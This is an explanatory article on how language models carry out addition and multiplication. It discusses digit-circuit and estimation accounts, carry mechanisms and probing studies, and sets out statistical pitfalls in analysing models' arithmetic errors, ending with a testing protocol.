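| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
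| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

All three models write these answers as a single token, so the output format doesn't require them to treat the digits separately. Because an unrelated change would almost never produce the intended number, the results are strong evidence that the models treat the digits at least partly separately.

The groups of neurons aren't fully separate, however. When the researchers swapped the units neurons in Llama 3 8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 percentage points. The intended answer gained 31 points, and other combinations of digits from the two sums gained 18. The remaining 30 points went to answers that don't combine the two sums. The groups are large, and about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer of Llama 3 8B belong to one of them. The table uses the selection threshold that worked best for each group.

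On this account, if one group fails, a single digit should be wrong, by any amount. That fits Llama 3 8B's errors in long sums, where Levy and Geva found that about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit. But the match doesn't show which group fails or why. Baeumel and colleagues found the groups using carry-free sums, and Llama 3 8B got 100% of those right.

The researchers also tested whether a carry moves with the digit that produces it. They ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 = 578 and inserted the model's activity for the units digit from 347 + 415, where the units add up to 12. The model would answer 572 if only the digit moved, or 582 if the carry moved too. Answers like 572 gained much more probability than answers like 582. Likewise, moving a carry from the tens gave 528 more often than 628. They conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carries.

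The earlier lookahead study by some of the same researchers found the opposite in Gemma 2 9B, where replacing the tens activity raised the hundreds digit by 1. Tokenization may explain the difference. Gemma writes one digit at a time, so the tens matter to its choice of hundreds digit only because they may carry. Llama has to produce the tens digit in the same pass as the hundreds digit, and may keep it separate from the carry. An error of -100 could therefore come from the tens neurons in Gemma and from a separate carry mechanism in Llama.

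### Separate digits or an overall size

The digit circuits and the heuristics may partly consist of the same neurons. Among the most selective neurons in each group, Baeumel and colleagues found one in the hundreds group that responds to results from 900 to 999 and one in the units group that responds to even results. Both would count as heuristics. But a neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 doesn't fit clearly into one group, because its range depends on both the tens and the hundreds. The researchers call this comparison preliminary.

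Digit and wave representations also overlap. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers gives the units digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe ordinary decimal notation as a kind of helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on. But on a circle for the tens digit, such as those Levy and Geva probe for, 30 and 39 share the same point, while on a wave that repeats every 100 numbers, 39 is much closer to 40 than to 30.

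The accounts conflict over how a model determines the digits above the units. In the two-route account, the model estimates the overall size of the answer, while in the digit-circuit account it computes each digit separately. Both accounts predict errors that are multiples of ten, but their predictions differ when the correct answer has a 9 or a 0 in the tens column. If the correct answer is 398 and the size estimate is a little high, the model writes 408. If only the tens digit changes, from 9 to 0, it writes 308. Anyone with enough wrong answers could sort them this way.

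The carry experiment on Llama 3 8B already provides some evidence against a simple nearest-number rule in that model, as long as swapping the units neurons didn't also disturb its estimate of the size. For 347 + 231 = 578, the closest number ending in 2 is 582, which is 4 away, while 572 is 6 away. A model that combined the new last digit with an unchanged size estimate should therefore favour 582, the answer with an extra carry. With random digits, the answer with the extra carry would be closer about half the time, but Llama clearly favoured answers without it.

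GPT-J's wrong answers that are exactly 10 too high or too low fit the two-route account better. Different models may use different methods, and we can't infer much about Claude from either result.

The two-route account also seems to conflict with the many errors at close carries. If a model computes the last digit exactly and combines it with a rough estimate of the sum, its answer is wrong when the estimate is off by more than 5, whatever the columns add up to, so close carries should be no harder than other sums.

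This holds only if the model writes the whole answer as one token. A model that writes one digit at a time has to produce the hundreds digit from the estimate alone, before the units digit can help. The estimate then acts as the noisy carry quantity that Wen and colleagues propose, which fails most often at close carries. So the same rough estimate could cause errors of 10 in one model and close-carry errors in another.

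Models with three-digit tokens would face the same difficulty with carries between tokens. This is consistent with GPT-3.5's errors of 1, nearly all of which fell on the last digit of a token. If the explanation is right, most of Claude Opus 4.1's close-carry errors should fall there too. None of these accounts explains misalignment, since the studies all use numbers of at most three digits.

### Predicting a rare failure

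For the large models, researchers mostly knew about the errors before they could explain the mechanism. Quirke and Barez worked out the mechanism first, using a one-layer network trained only on sums of two five-digit numbers. Its training data included 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

The network has three attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. To find the thousands digit, one head adds the thousands column without the carry. Another checks whether the hundreds column adds up to less than 9, exactly 9, or more than 9. The third checks whether the tens column carries. That gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez think the feed-forward layer has memorised the right digit for each one, but they haven't proved this experimentally.

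Replacing a head's output with its average tests that head's role. On sums without carries, doing this to the adding head raised the loss (a measure of how little probability the network gives to the correct digits) from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing it to either of the other heads raised the loss only to about 0.08.

This method uses only the next two columns, so it can handle a single cascading carry but not a longer one. In 45 + 55 = 100, the tens add up to 9 and the units carry, which the network can detect. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the hundreds and the tens both add up to 9. For the thousands digit, the heads detect a 9 in the hundreds and no carry from the tens, because none of them uses the units. The rule would then give 0 instead of 1, a signed error of -1000.

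Quirke and Barez report that their analysis predicted this kind of failure and that experiments confirmed it. The loss was low on simple cases like 45 + 55 and high on the longer cascades. With random digits, this problem would arise in the thousands column in only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.45% of sums. A test of 1,000 random sums would include four or five of them, and a researcher who didn't know the mechanism might mistake the errors for noise.

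If the researchers are right about the 60 combinations, the network looks up every digit in a memorised table. It can still solve sums it has never seen, and its errors come from what the table leaves out.

Large models may not have the same limit. In the lookahead study, Llama 3 8B got all 100 cascading carries right, although those crossed only one column that added up to 9. Networks built to add can also avoid the limit. For a follow-up paper, *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), Quirke, Neo and Barez trained what they describe as an accurate model for six-digit addition and worked out its algorithm. They then copied the relevant parts into a larger network, which used them for both addition and subtraction.

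### Correct answers behind wrong ones

When a model writes a wrong answer, its activations may still encode the right one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested this with Gemma 2 2B on sums of two three-digit numbers. They trained probes on the activations just before the model writes its answer. One set of probes predicted the hundreds digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the correct one.

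The experiment used 800 sums, chosen so that the model got about half of them wrong. In the last few layers, the best probes predicted the model's own digit about 92% of the time and the correct digit more than 90% of the time. A probe that only read off the model's answer would predict the correct digit about half the time. Even if the probes were right on every sum the model got right, they must also have predicted the correct digit for at least 80% of the sums it got wrong.

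Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes had themselves learned to add. They trained probes on an early layer, where the probes could read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes could add, they should have been able to predict the answer there too, but they predicted it well only in much later layers.

That makes it unlikely that the probes did the whole sum, but they may have done part of it. By the later layers, the model may have computed the column sums and some information about the carry, which the probe then combines. With only 560 training sums, a probe could plausibly learn to combine them but not to do the whole calculation. One of the successful probes only measures an angle in a two-dimensional projection of the activations, so any remaining step must be fairly simple. Sun and colleagues think the probes probably refine "partial, noisy information"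 about the result.

Wen and colleagues had less success with Qwen3-4B, where their probes fixed only 30% of the wrong digits. Their task, adding three ten-digit numbers, was harder, and the two sets of probes had different training data. Neither study alone is enough to conclude how often models have the correct answer available.

Sun and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's digit would be wrong. Most were right more than 90% of the time, and some approached 95%, on a set in which half the answers were wrong. If a model got 95% of 1,000 sums right, a probe with 90% accuracy on both right and wrong answers would flag 45 of the 50 errors but also 95 correct answers, so about two thirds of its warnings would be false.

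The results show that a model can write a wrong digit even when its activations contain much of the information needed for the right one. In the network that Du and colleagues trained on false sums, memorised answers overrode correct digits from earlier layers. Nikankin and colleagues found weak support for correct answers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a faulty last stage. Either problem would also produce errors without any gap in what the model had learned about addition. A wrong carry in 246 + 155 is therefore not enough to conclude that the model failed to detect the carry, because it may have detected the carry and given it too little weight.

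Other errors look more like the result of missing information. When GPT-3.5 wrote a wrong fourth digit in long sums, it spread its probability over about eight options. The correct digit might still have been present in an earlier layer and lost before the output. Probes of GPT-3.5's activations could test this, but only OpenAI has access to them.

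## How error analysis misleads

Anyone who sorts enough wrong answers will find patterns in them. If we check ten unrelated properties of a model's errors, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by accident, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Other patterns are real but come from the test sums, the model's habits in writing numbers, or the way researchers read its replies, rather than from how the model adds.

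### Percentages without a baseline

Bolton and colleagues (October 2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from one digit times one digit to three digits times four. Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and 92.7% of those wrong digits had the right parity, meaning they were even when the correct digit was even and odd when it was odd. For 37 × 24 = 888, an answer of 868 would keep the parity of the tens digit, but 878 would not.

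For any correct digit, four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity, so random wrong digits would match its parity 44.4% of the time. The test included nearly every pair of two-digit numbers in both orders, so some errors may be near-duplicates. Even if we counted only half of the 3,542 errors, chance couldn't explain the gap of 48 percentage points between that rate and the observed one.

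The units column looks almost as impressive, since 89.8% of the wrong digits there had the right parity. But a product is odd only when both numbers are odd, so 75% of the correct units digits were even, and most of the units digits that Qwen wrote were even too. Bolton and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline from the model's own digits. If $p(d)$ is the share of the model's digits in a column that are $d$, then for an error where the correct digit is $y$,

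$$P(\text{same parity}) = \frac{\sum_{d \neq y,\ d \equiv y \ (\text{mod } 2)} p(d)}{\sum_{d \neq y} p(d)}$$

Averaged over the errors, this gives 79.1% for the units and about 44% for every other column. The units digits are therefore 11 points above chance, not 45.

A bias in the model's digits raises the baseline only when the correct digits have a similar bias. If a model wrote even digits 90% of the time regardless of the problem, but only half of the correct digits were even, its errors would still match the parity of the correct digits about 44% of the time. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found that the first wrong digit in a model's answer tends to be small. That bias would raise the baseline most for a number's leading digit, because correct leading digits are often small too.

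A pattern also needs checking in other models. The table shows the results for all five.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Correct products |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

Llama and Gemma were at chance. Llama normally groups up to three digits in a token, but separating the digits with spaces didn't produce the effect either. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these models may be too inaccurate to show it. Until someone finds the effect in a more accurate model from another family, the evidence supports it only for Qwen models.

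In the two highest columns, Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits rarely had the same parity as the correct digits, and most were off by 1 (64% in one column and 85% in the other). An error of 1 always changes a digit's parity, so these are not separate findings. In the column where 85% of the errors were off by 1, at most 15% could have kept the correct parity.

Fitted curves should also be compared with a baseline. Bolton and colleagues fitted the noisy-rounding formula to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two-digit numbers. The best fit had an $R^2$ of -1.74, so its squared errors totalled 2.74 times those of a flat line at the average error rate. A fitted curve can do worse than a flat line when it has the wrong shape, and this formula always predicts 50% errors at whole numbers. The carry quantity also behaves differently in multiplication, where it can reach 17 even for two-digit numbers. The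 result doesn't refute the formula for addition, where Wen and colleagues counted only errors of 1 in their fit.

### Numbers that models tend to write

Round numbers are common in text, so a model may write them often for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. GPT-3's tokeniser suggests how large this effect could be. *bpe blues +* reports that about 45% of three-digit numbers had their own token, but Singh and Strouse found that nearly all multiples of ten did. Multiples of ten therefore made up about 22% of the three-digit numbers with their own token. If GPT-3 had answered by picking one of these tokens at random, it would have given more than twice as many round answers as if it had picked from all three-digit numbers.

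How often a number appears in text can also affect whether a model gets it right. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4's accuracy at counting the words in a list correlated more strongly with how often the correct number appears in web text (0.84) than with the number's size (0.70). The model did much better when the answer was a common number than when it was one or two away from a common number. A test that compares round answers with their neighbours could therefore find a difference in accuracy even if both need the same calculation.

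How much models favor or avoid round numbers depends on the task. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), between 89% and 100% of the percentages that models gave in investment advice were multiples of 5, compared with the 20% we'd expect if all percentages were equally likely. But in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), where models picked a number between 1 and 30, those trained to follow instructions chose multiples of ten at only 6% of the expected rate. Base models, which lack that training, chose them slightly more often than expected. A baseline for round answers must therefore come from the same model doing the same kind of task.

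A round answer can be wrong by a multiple of ten only when the correct sum is also round, and only a tenth of random sums are. This objection therefore doesn't overturn Levy and Geva's main finding. But if a researcher tests a model mostly on prices or other round amounts, a tendency to round could look like an ability to compute the units digit exactly.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, show how to separate round answers from round errors. They asked 205 models to count identical items in sequences of increasing length, and plotted each answer against the correct count. They found both horizontal lines, where a model kept giving the same round answer, such as 200, and diagonal lines, where a model's answer rose with the correct count but was always off by the same round amount, such as 100 too low.

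One model that Dai and Fan tested, gemini-3.7-flash, was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 wrong answers beyond the length where its counting broke down. The model might have lost the hundred while writing the number, so Dai and Fan asked for the answer in other forms. It was still exactly 100 too low in 31 of 62 errors when it used English words, and in 42 of 58 when it put spaces between the digits. That makes a mistake in writing the number unlikely, although the model reasoned before it answered and could have lost the hundred then. Since the task was counting, the result also shows that an error of exactly 100 need not come from a mistake in adding two written numbers.

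Small errors can also come from a model favouring certain numbers. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Qwen 2.5 32B tended to answer 12 when a list had 11 common words and 14 when it had 15. If we saw only the first result, we might conclude that the model had counted a word twice. A bias towards certain even numbers explains both results better than a single kind of counting mistake does.

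We can control for a model's habit of favouring certain numbers by shuffling the data. We pair each wrong answer with the correct answer to another sum of the same length, and count how often the difference is a multiple of ten. The shuffled data contain the same favoured numbers and the same test sums, but the wrong answers are no longer paired with their own questions. If differences that are multiples of ten are as common in the shuffled data as in the original, we don't need a theory of how the model adds to explain them.

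### When an error fits a category

Bie and colleagues describe their two main categories as mistakes "consistent with" misalignment or a close-carry error. The wording matters because an answer can meet the rule for either category even if the model didn't make the corresponding mistake.

Some wrong digits fit the close-carry rule by accident. Since 19% of columns are close carries and only one of the nine possible wrong digits fits the rule, a random wrong digit would look like a close-carry error about $0.19 \times \frac{1}{9}$, or 2%, of the time. If a model's digits are usually off by 1 for some reason unrelated to carrying, only the direction has to match, and the chance rises to nearly 10%.

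Suppose that a share $s$ of the errors match a category, and that errors with other causes match it with probability $c$. The share that we can't attribute to chance is

$$f = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

If 60% of a model's errors look like close carries, correcting for chance matches gives 59% with $c = 2\%$ and 56% with $c = 10\%$. Chance matches are a minor problem when close carries make up a large share of the errors, but they matter much more for a category that contains only 5% of the errors. *One Size Fits None* uses the same formula to measure excess rounding.

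The order of the rules can also affect the counts. Bie and colleagues put each error into the first category it matches, and they check for misalignment before close carries. The order makes little difference in their data because few answers matched both rules. If the categories overlapped more, one theory could appear to explain most of the errors because its rule came first.

Even after chance is ruled out, an error can have more than one possible cause. For example, a model might answer 147 + 252 with 400 instead of 399. The first wrong digit is 1 too high and the tens column adds up to 9, so the answer counts as a close-carry error. But the model could also have overestimated the total by 1, or it could have a tendency to write round numbers.

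For 642 + 251 = 893, an answer of 993 would be much clearer evidence of a mistaken carry. The tens again add up to 9, and an extra carry into the hundreds would explain the error, but 993 is neither round nor close to the correct answer. Even this test can fail, because models often produce later digits that bring a wrong answer closer to the correct one. The model might carry by mistake, write the 9, and then continue with 00 or 03, giving 900 or 903 instead of 993.

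### Later digits depend on earlier ones

The last digit of 592 × 392 = 232064 depends only on the last digits of the two factors, since 2 × 2 = 4. Yet Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found that models were bad at predicting the last digit of such products and much better at predicting the first, which is harder to calculate.

When the models were given all the correct digits except the last one, they assigned a higher probability to the correct last digit. For products of two five-digit numbers, the average probability rose from 0.13 to 0.43 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.22 to 0.55 for Mistral 7B. The earlier digits aren't needed to calculate the last one, but they evidently affect these models' predictions.

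Each of the Llama averages comes from only ten problems. Some of the improvement may also come from better predictions of where the number ends. For 592 × 392, the most common prediction in place of the last digit was the end of the answer. A model that has already written a wrong or incomplete answer may not reliably predict how many digits remain.

In either case, a wrong last digit doesn't show that the model failed to recall 2 × 2, and several wrong digits in one answer aren't independent pieces of evidence. One remedy is to analyse only the first wrong digit. Another is to supply the correct digits up to each position and see what the model writes next. The second method can show whether the model would have got the later columns right without the earlier mistake, but it no longer measures what the model does on its own.

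### Choosing which number to score

Some errors depend on how researchers extract an answer. Bie and colleagues choose the number in a reply that is closest to the correct sum in edit distance. If a model replied that 147 + 255 might be 412 but then settled on 518, they would score 412 and record an error of exactly 10, although the model's final answer was wrong by 116.

The rule can even create a pattern from random numbers. A random three-digit string has a 2.7% chance of differing from the correct answer in exactly one digit. If a reply contained ten random strings, there would be a 24% chance that at least one differed this way, and the rule would pick it unless another was closer. This probably had little effect on the results of Bie and colleagues, because they told the models to write just the answer, but it could seriously distort an analysis of replies with written working.

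A better rule for picking out a model's answer from its reply doesn't use the correct answer. *RepProbe* (2026), a test of how well models count repeated actions in videos, takes the last whole number between a pair of answer markers if the reply has those markers. This kind of rule can still pick the wrong number, but it has no built-in bias towards small errors.

### Averages and small samples

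In *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4* (2024), John Loeber asked GPT-4 to add lists of up to 24 numbers between 812,300 and 812,400, with 20 lists of each length. On average, the answers looked fairly close. But the individual answers for lists of 24 were nearly all off by either about 0.2% or about -16.67%. He suggests that GPT-4 handled the sums in two different ways.

The larger error could come from leaving out 4 of the 24 numbers. Because the numbers are all nearly equal, that would make the total 4/24, or 16.67%, too low. The smaller errors are about 39,000, far less than any one of the numbers, so a left-out number can't explain them. If half of the answers had each kind of error, the average error would be about -8.2%. That is close to what we'd expect if the model always left out two numbers, even though no answer would have had that error.

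We still can't tell whether GPT-4 skipped four of the 24 numbers. Because the numbers were nearly equal, it might instead have multiplied a typical value by 20 rather than 24. To distinguish these explanations, we could use numbers of very different sizes, chosen so that leaving out any combination of them gives a different total. Plotting every signed error before calculating an average also helps.

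A small average error can mislead even when the errors are all of one kind. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were off by 1.1% on average, which Bolton and colleagues rightly take as a sign that the model usually got the general size right. But this doesn't show that the model estimated the size, because a single wrong digit can also cause a small error. For example, answering 5465 instead of 5445 for 99 × 55 gets only the tens digit wrong and is off by only 0.4%.

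Error analysis can also mislead when there are few errors to analyse. When Singh and Strouse used commas to group the digits, GPT-3.5 got only 25 of 1,300 sums wrong. They tested whether the model was replacing correct tokens with more common ones, using each token's position in the tokeniser's vocabulary as a rough measure of frequency. In 15 of the 25 errors (60%), the wrong token was the more common one.

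The paper reports a p-value of 0.115 for this result, but that figure leaves out the probability of getting exactly 15. The probability that 15 or more of the 25 wrong tokens would be the more common ones by chance is about 21%. The data are compatible with a true share from about 40% to 77%, so they neither establish nor rule out a substantial effect. Researchers would need about 190 errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 60%.

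Without commas there were 425 errors, and the wrong token was more common than the correct one in 238 of them (56%). This is better evidence that frequency has a small effect. Frequency doesn't seem to explain the errors of 1. Of the correct token and its two neighbours, GPT-3.5 produced the most common in 7 of 24 such errors with commas and 17 of 53 without, about the one in three we'd expect by chance.

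The number of errors we need depends on how much the competing predictions differ. A sample of 25 can be enough when the difference is large. Of the 25 errors with commas, 24 were off by 1, while random wrong digits would be off by 1 only about 20% of the time.

### Hidden reasoning, tools and randomness

A model's error pattern can change completely if it does some of its work where the reader can't see it. When a model uses code to add, its remaining wrong sums may come from mistakes in copying the numbers rather than in adding them. Hidden reasoning is harder to notice because the reply can still be a single number.

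The number of tokens a model generates can show whether it reasoned before answering. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning turned on and off, after checking that the setting had taken effect. With reasoning on, the typical model used 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in how far the models could count was zero. If a model generates hundreds of tokens to answer 147 + 255, we shouldn't treat its errors as evidence about a single forward pass.

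Randomness in choosing tokens also affects accuracy. The "temperature" setting controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. In a further test with larger numbers, Loeber found that GPT-4 got 70% of sums right at first and 93.5% when he set the temperature to zero. The first figure comes from a much smaller sample, so the difference is approximate. With a stronger prompt, accuracy rose to 97.5%. In some of the original errors, the model may already have given the correct answer the highest probability.

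### Different methods, the same errors

Even if we have measured the errors correctly and compared them with chance, several methods of adding may predict them. Bolton and colleagues think that Qwen3.5-2B may represent a digit's parity (whether it is even or odd) more reliably than the digit itself. Errors with the right parity would then occur when the model represents the parity correctly but not the digit.

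The weaker effect in the other two Qwen models, at 68% and 70%, doesn't require this. Suppose a model misreads the tens digit of one number and then multiplies correctly. If it reads 37 × 24 as 47 × 24, the product rises by 240, so its tens digit changes from 8 to 2 and remains even. Averaged over all possible digits, when such a misreading makes the product's tens digit wrong, the wrong digit has the same parity as the correct one 66% of the time.

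Another method could produce a similar figure. About half of all products are multiples of 4, and the units digit of a multiple of 4 determines the parity of its tens digit. For example, every multiple of 4 that ends in 2 has an odd tens digit (12, 32, 52). If a model got the units digit right and wrote a multiple of 4 whenever the correct product was one, but otherwise chose wrong tens digits at random, about 72% of those wrong digits would have the right parity.

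Neither method explains the 92.7% for Qwen3.5-2B, so its errors are better evidence for something closer to what Bolton and colleagues propose. They leave the necessary probes and interventions to future work. In the meantime, they could count parity separately for products that are multiples of 4 and for those that aren't. If the effect were much stronger for the multiples of 4, the relationship between the last two digits would probably be part of the cause.

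Error analysis also discards the correct answers, which are often needed to choose between theories. In the same test, Qwen3.5-2B got about 79% of all tens digits right, but it got their parity right about 98.5% of the time. The 92.7% figure covers only the digits it got wrong, so it doesn't measure the model's overall reliability.

Two models could each make 90% of their mistakes at close carries, even if one gets one close carry in a thousand wrong and the other gets one in three wrong. The first has a carrying method that nearly always works, while the second barely has one. To tell them apart, we also have to count the close carries each model got right.

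Leaving out correct answers can also suggest a cause where there is none. About 70% of random three-digit sums have a carry out of the units or the tens, so a model that is equally likely to fail with or without a carry will make about 70% of its errors on sums with one. Carrying would seem to be the cause if we looked only at the wrong answers.

### A protocol for testing an explanation

No single precaution deals with all these problems, but a study could combine them as follows.

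1. Write down the predictions before collecting the errors that will test them. They should include results that would count against the theory. If a missed carry out of the units is the only cause of errors of -10, for example, these errors shouldn't occur when the units add up to less than 10. Exploring the data first is fine, as long as the test uses new sums. Singh and Strouse noticed in a set of 90 problems that GPT-3.5 often failed when the answer was longer than both numbers, and then checked this on 1,300 new ones.

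2. Balance the carries and the lengths. Singh and Strouse used 100 problems for each of 13 combinations of number and answer lengths. A study of carrying should also include equal numbers of sums with no carry, a close carry and a cascading carry, and the correct answers should end in every digit equally often. Otherwise a difference in length or roundness can look like an effect of carrying. Keep the correct replies, so that it is possible to calculate error rates for each type of sum.

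3. Vary the tokens while keeping the sum the same. Separators can change how a model receives the digits, and asking for the answer in words can change how it writes them. If the errors move with the token boundaries, tokenisation is at least part of the cause. The separators need controls of their own, such as the misplaced commas that Singh and Strouse tried, because any unusual format may lower accuracy.

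4. Record the output probabilities as well as the answer. For GPT-3.5, the entropy was about 0.45 when it made an error of 1, compared with 0.03 when it got a sum right, so many of its errors came with visible uncertainty. With single-digit tokens, the probability of the first token isn't the probability of a whole number. As *RepProbe* points out, a first token of "1" could be the answer 1 or the start of any number from 10 to 19. The record should also include the temperature, the number of tokens generated, and any use of reasoning or tools.

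5. Simulate the rival explanations. Write one program that adds correctly but misses some carries, another that combines an exact units digit with a noisy estimate, and a third that tends to round. Give them the same sums as the model, and extract and classify their answers by the same rules. The theory should predict the whole distribution of signed errors better than its rivals do, including how often each type of sum goes wrong. The simulations also show how many errors the study needs to tell the theories apart.

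6. Apply the unchanged rules to models that played no part in developing the theory. Singh and Strouse repeated their comma test on five other models, but all five came from OpenAI and grouped digits in the same way. A stronger test would include models from other companies, with different tokenisers but similar accuracy, so that neither a shared design nor a difference in ability could explain the result.
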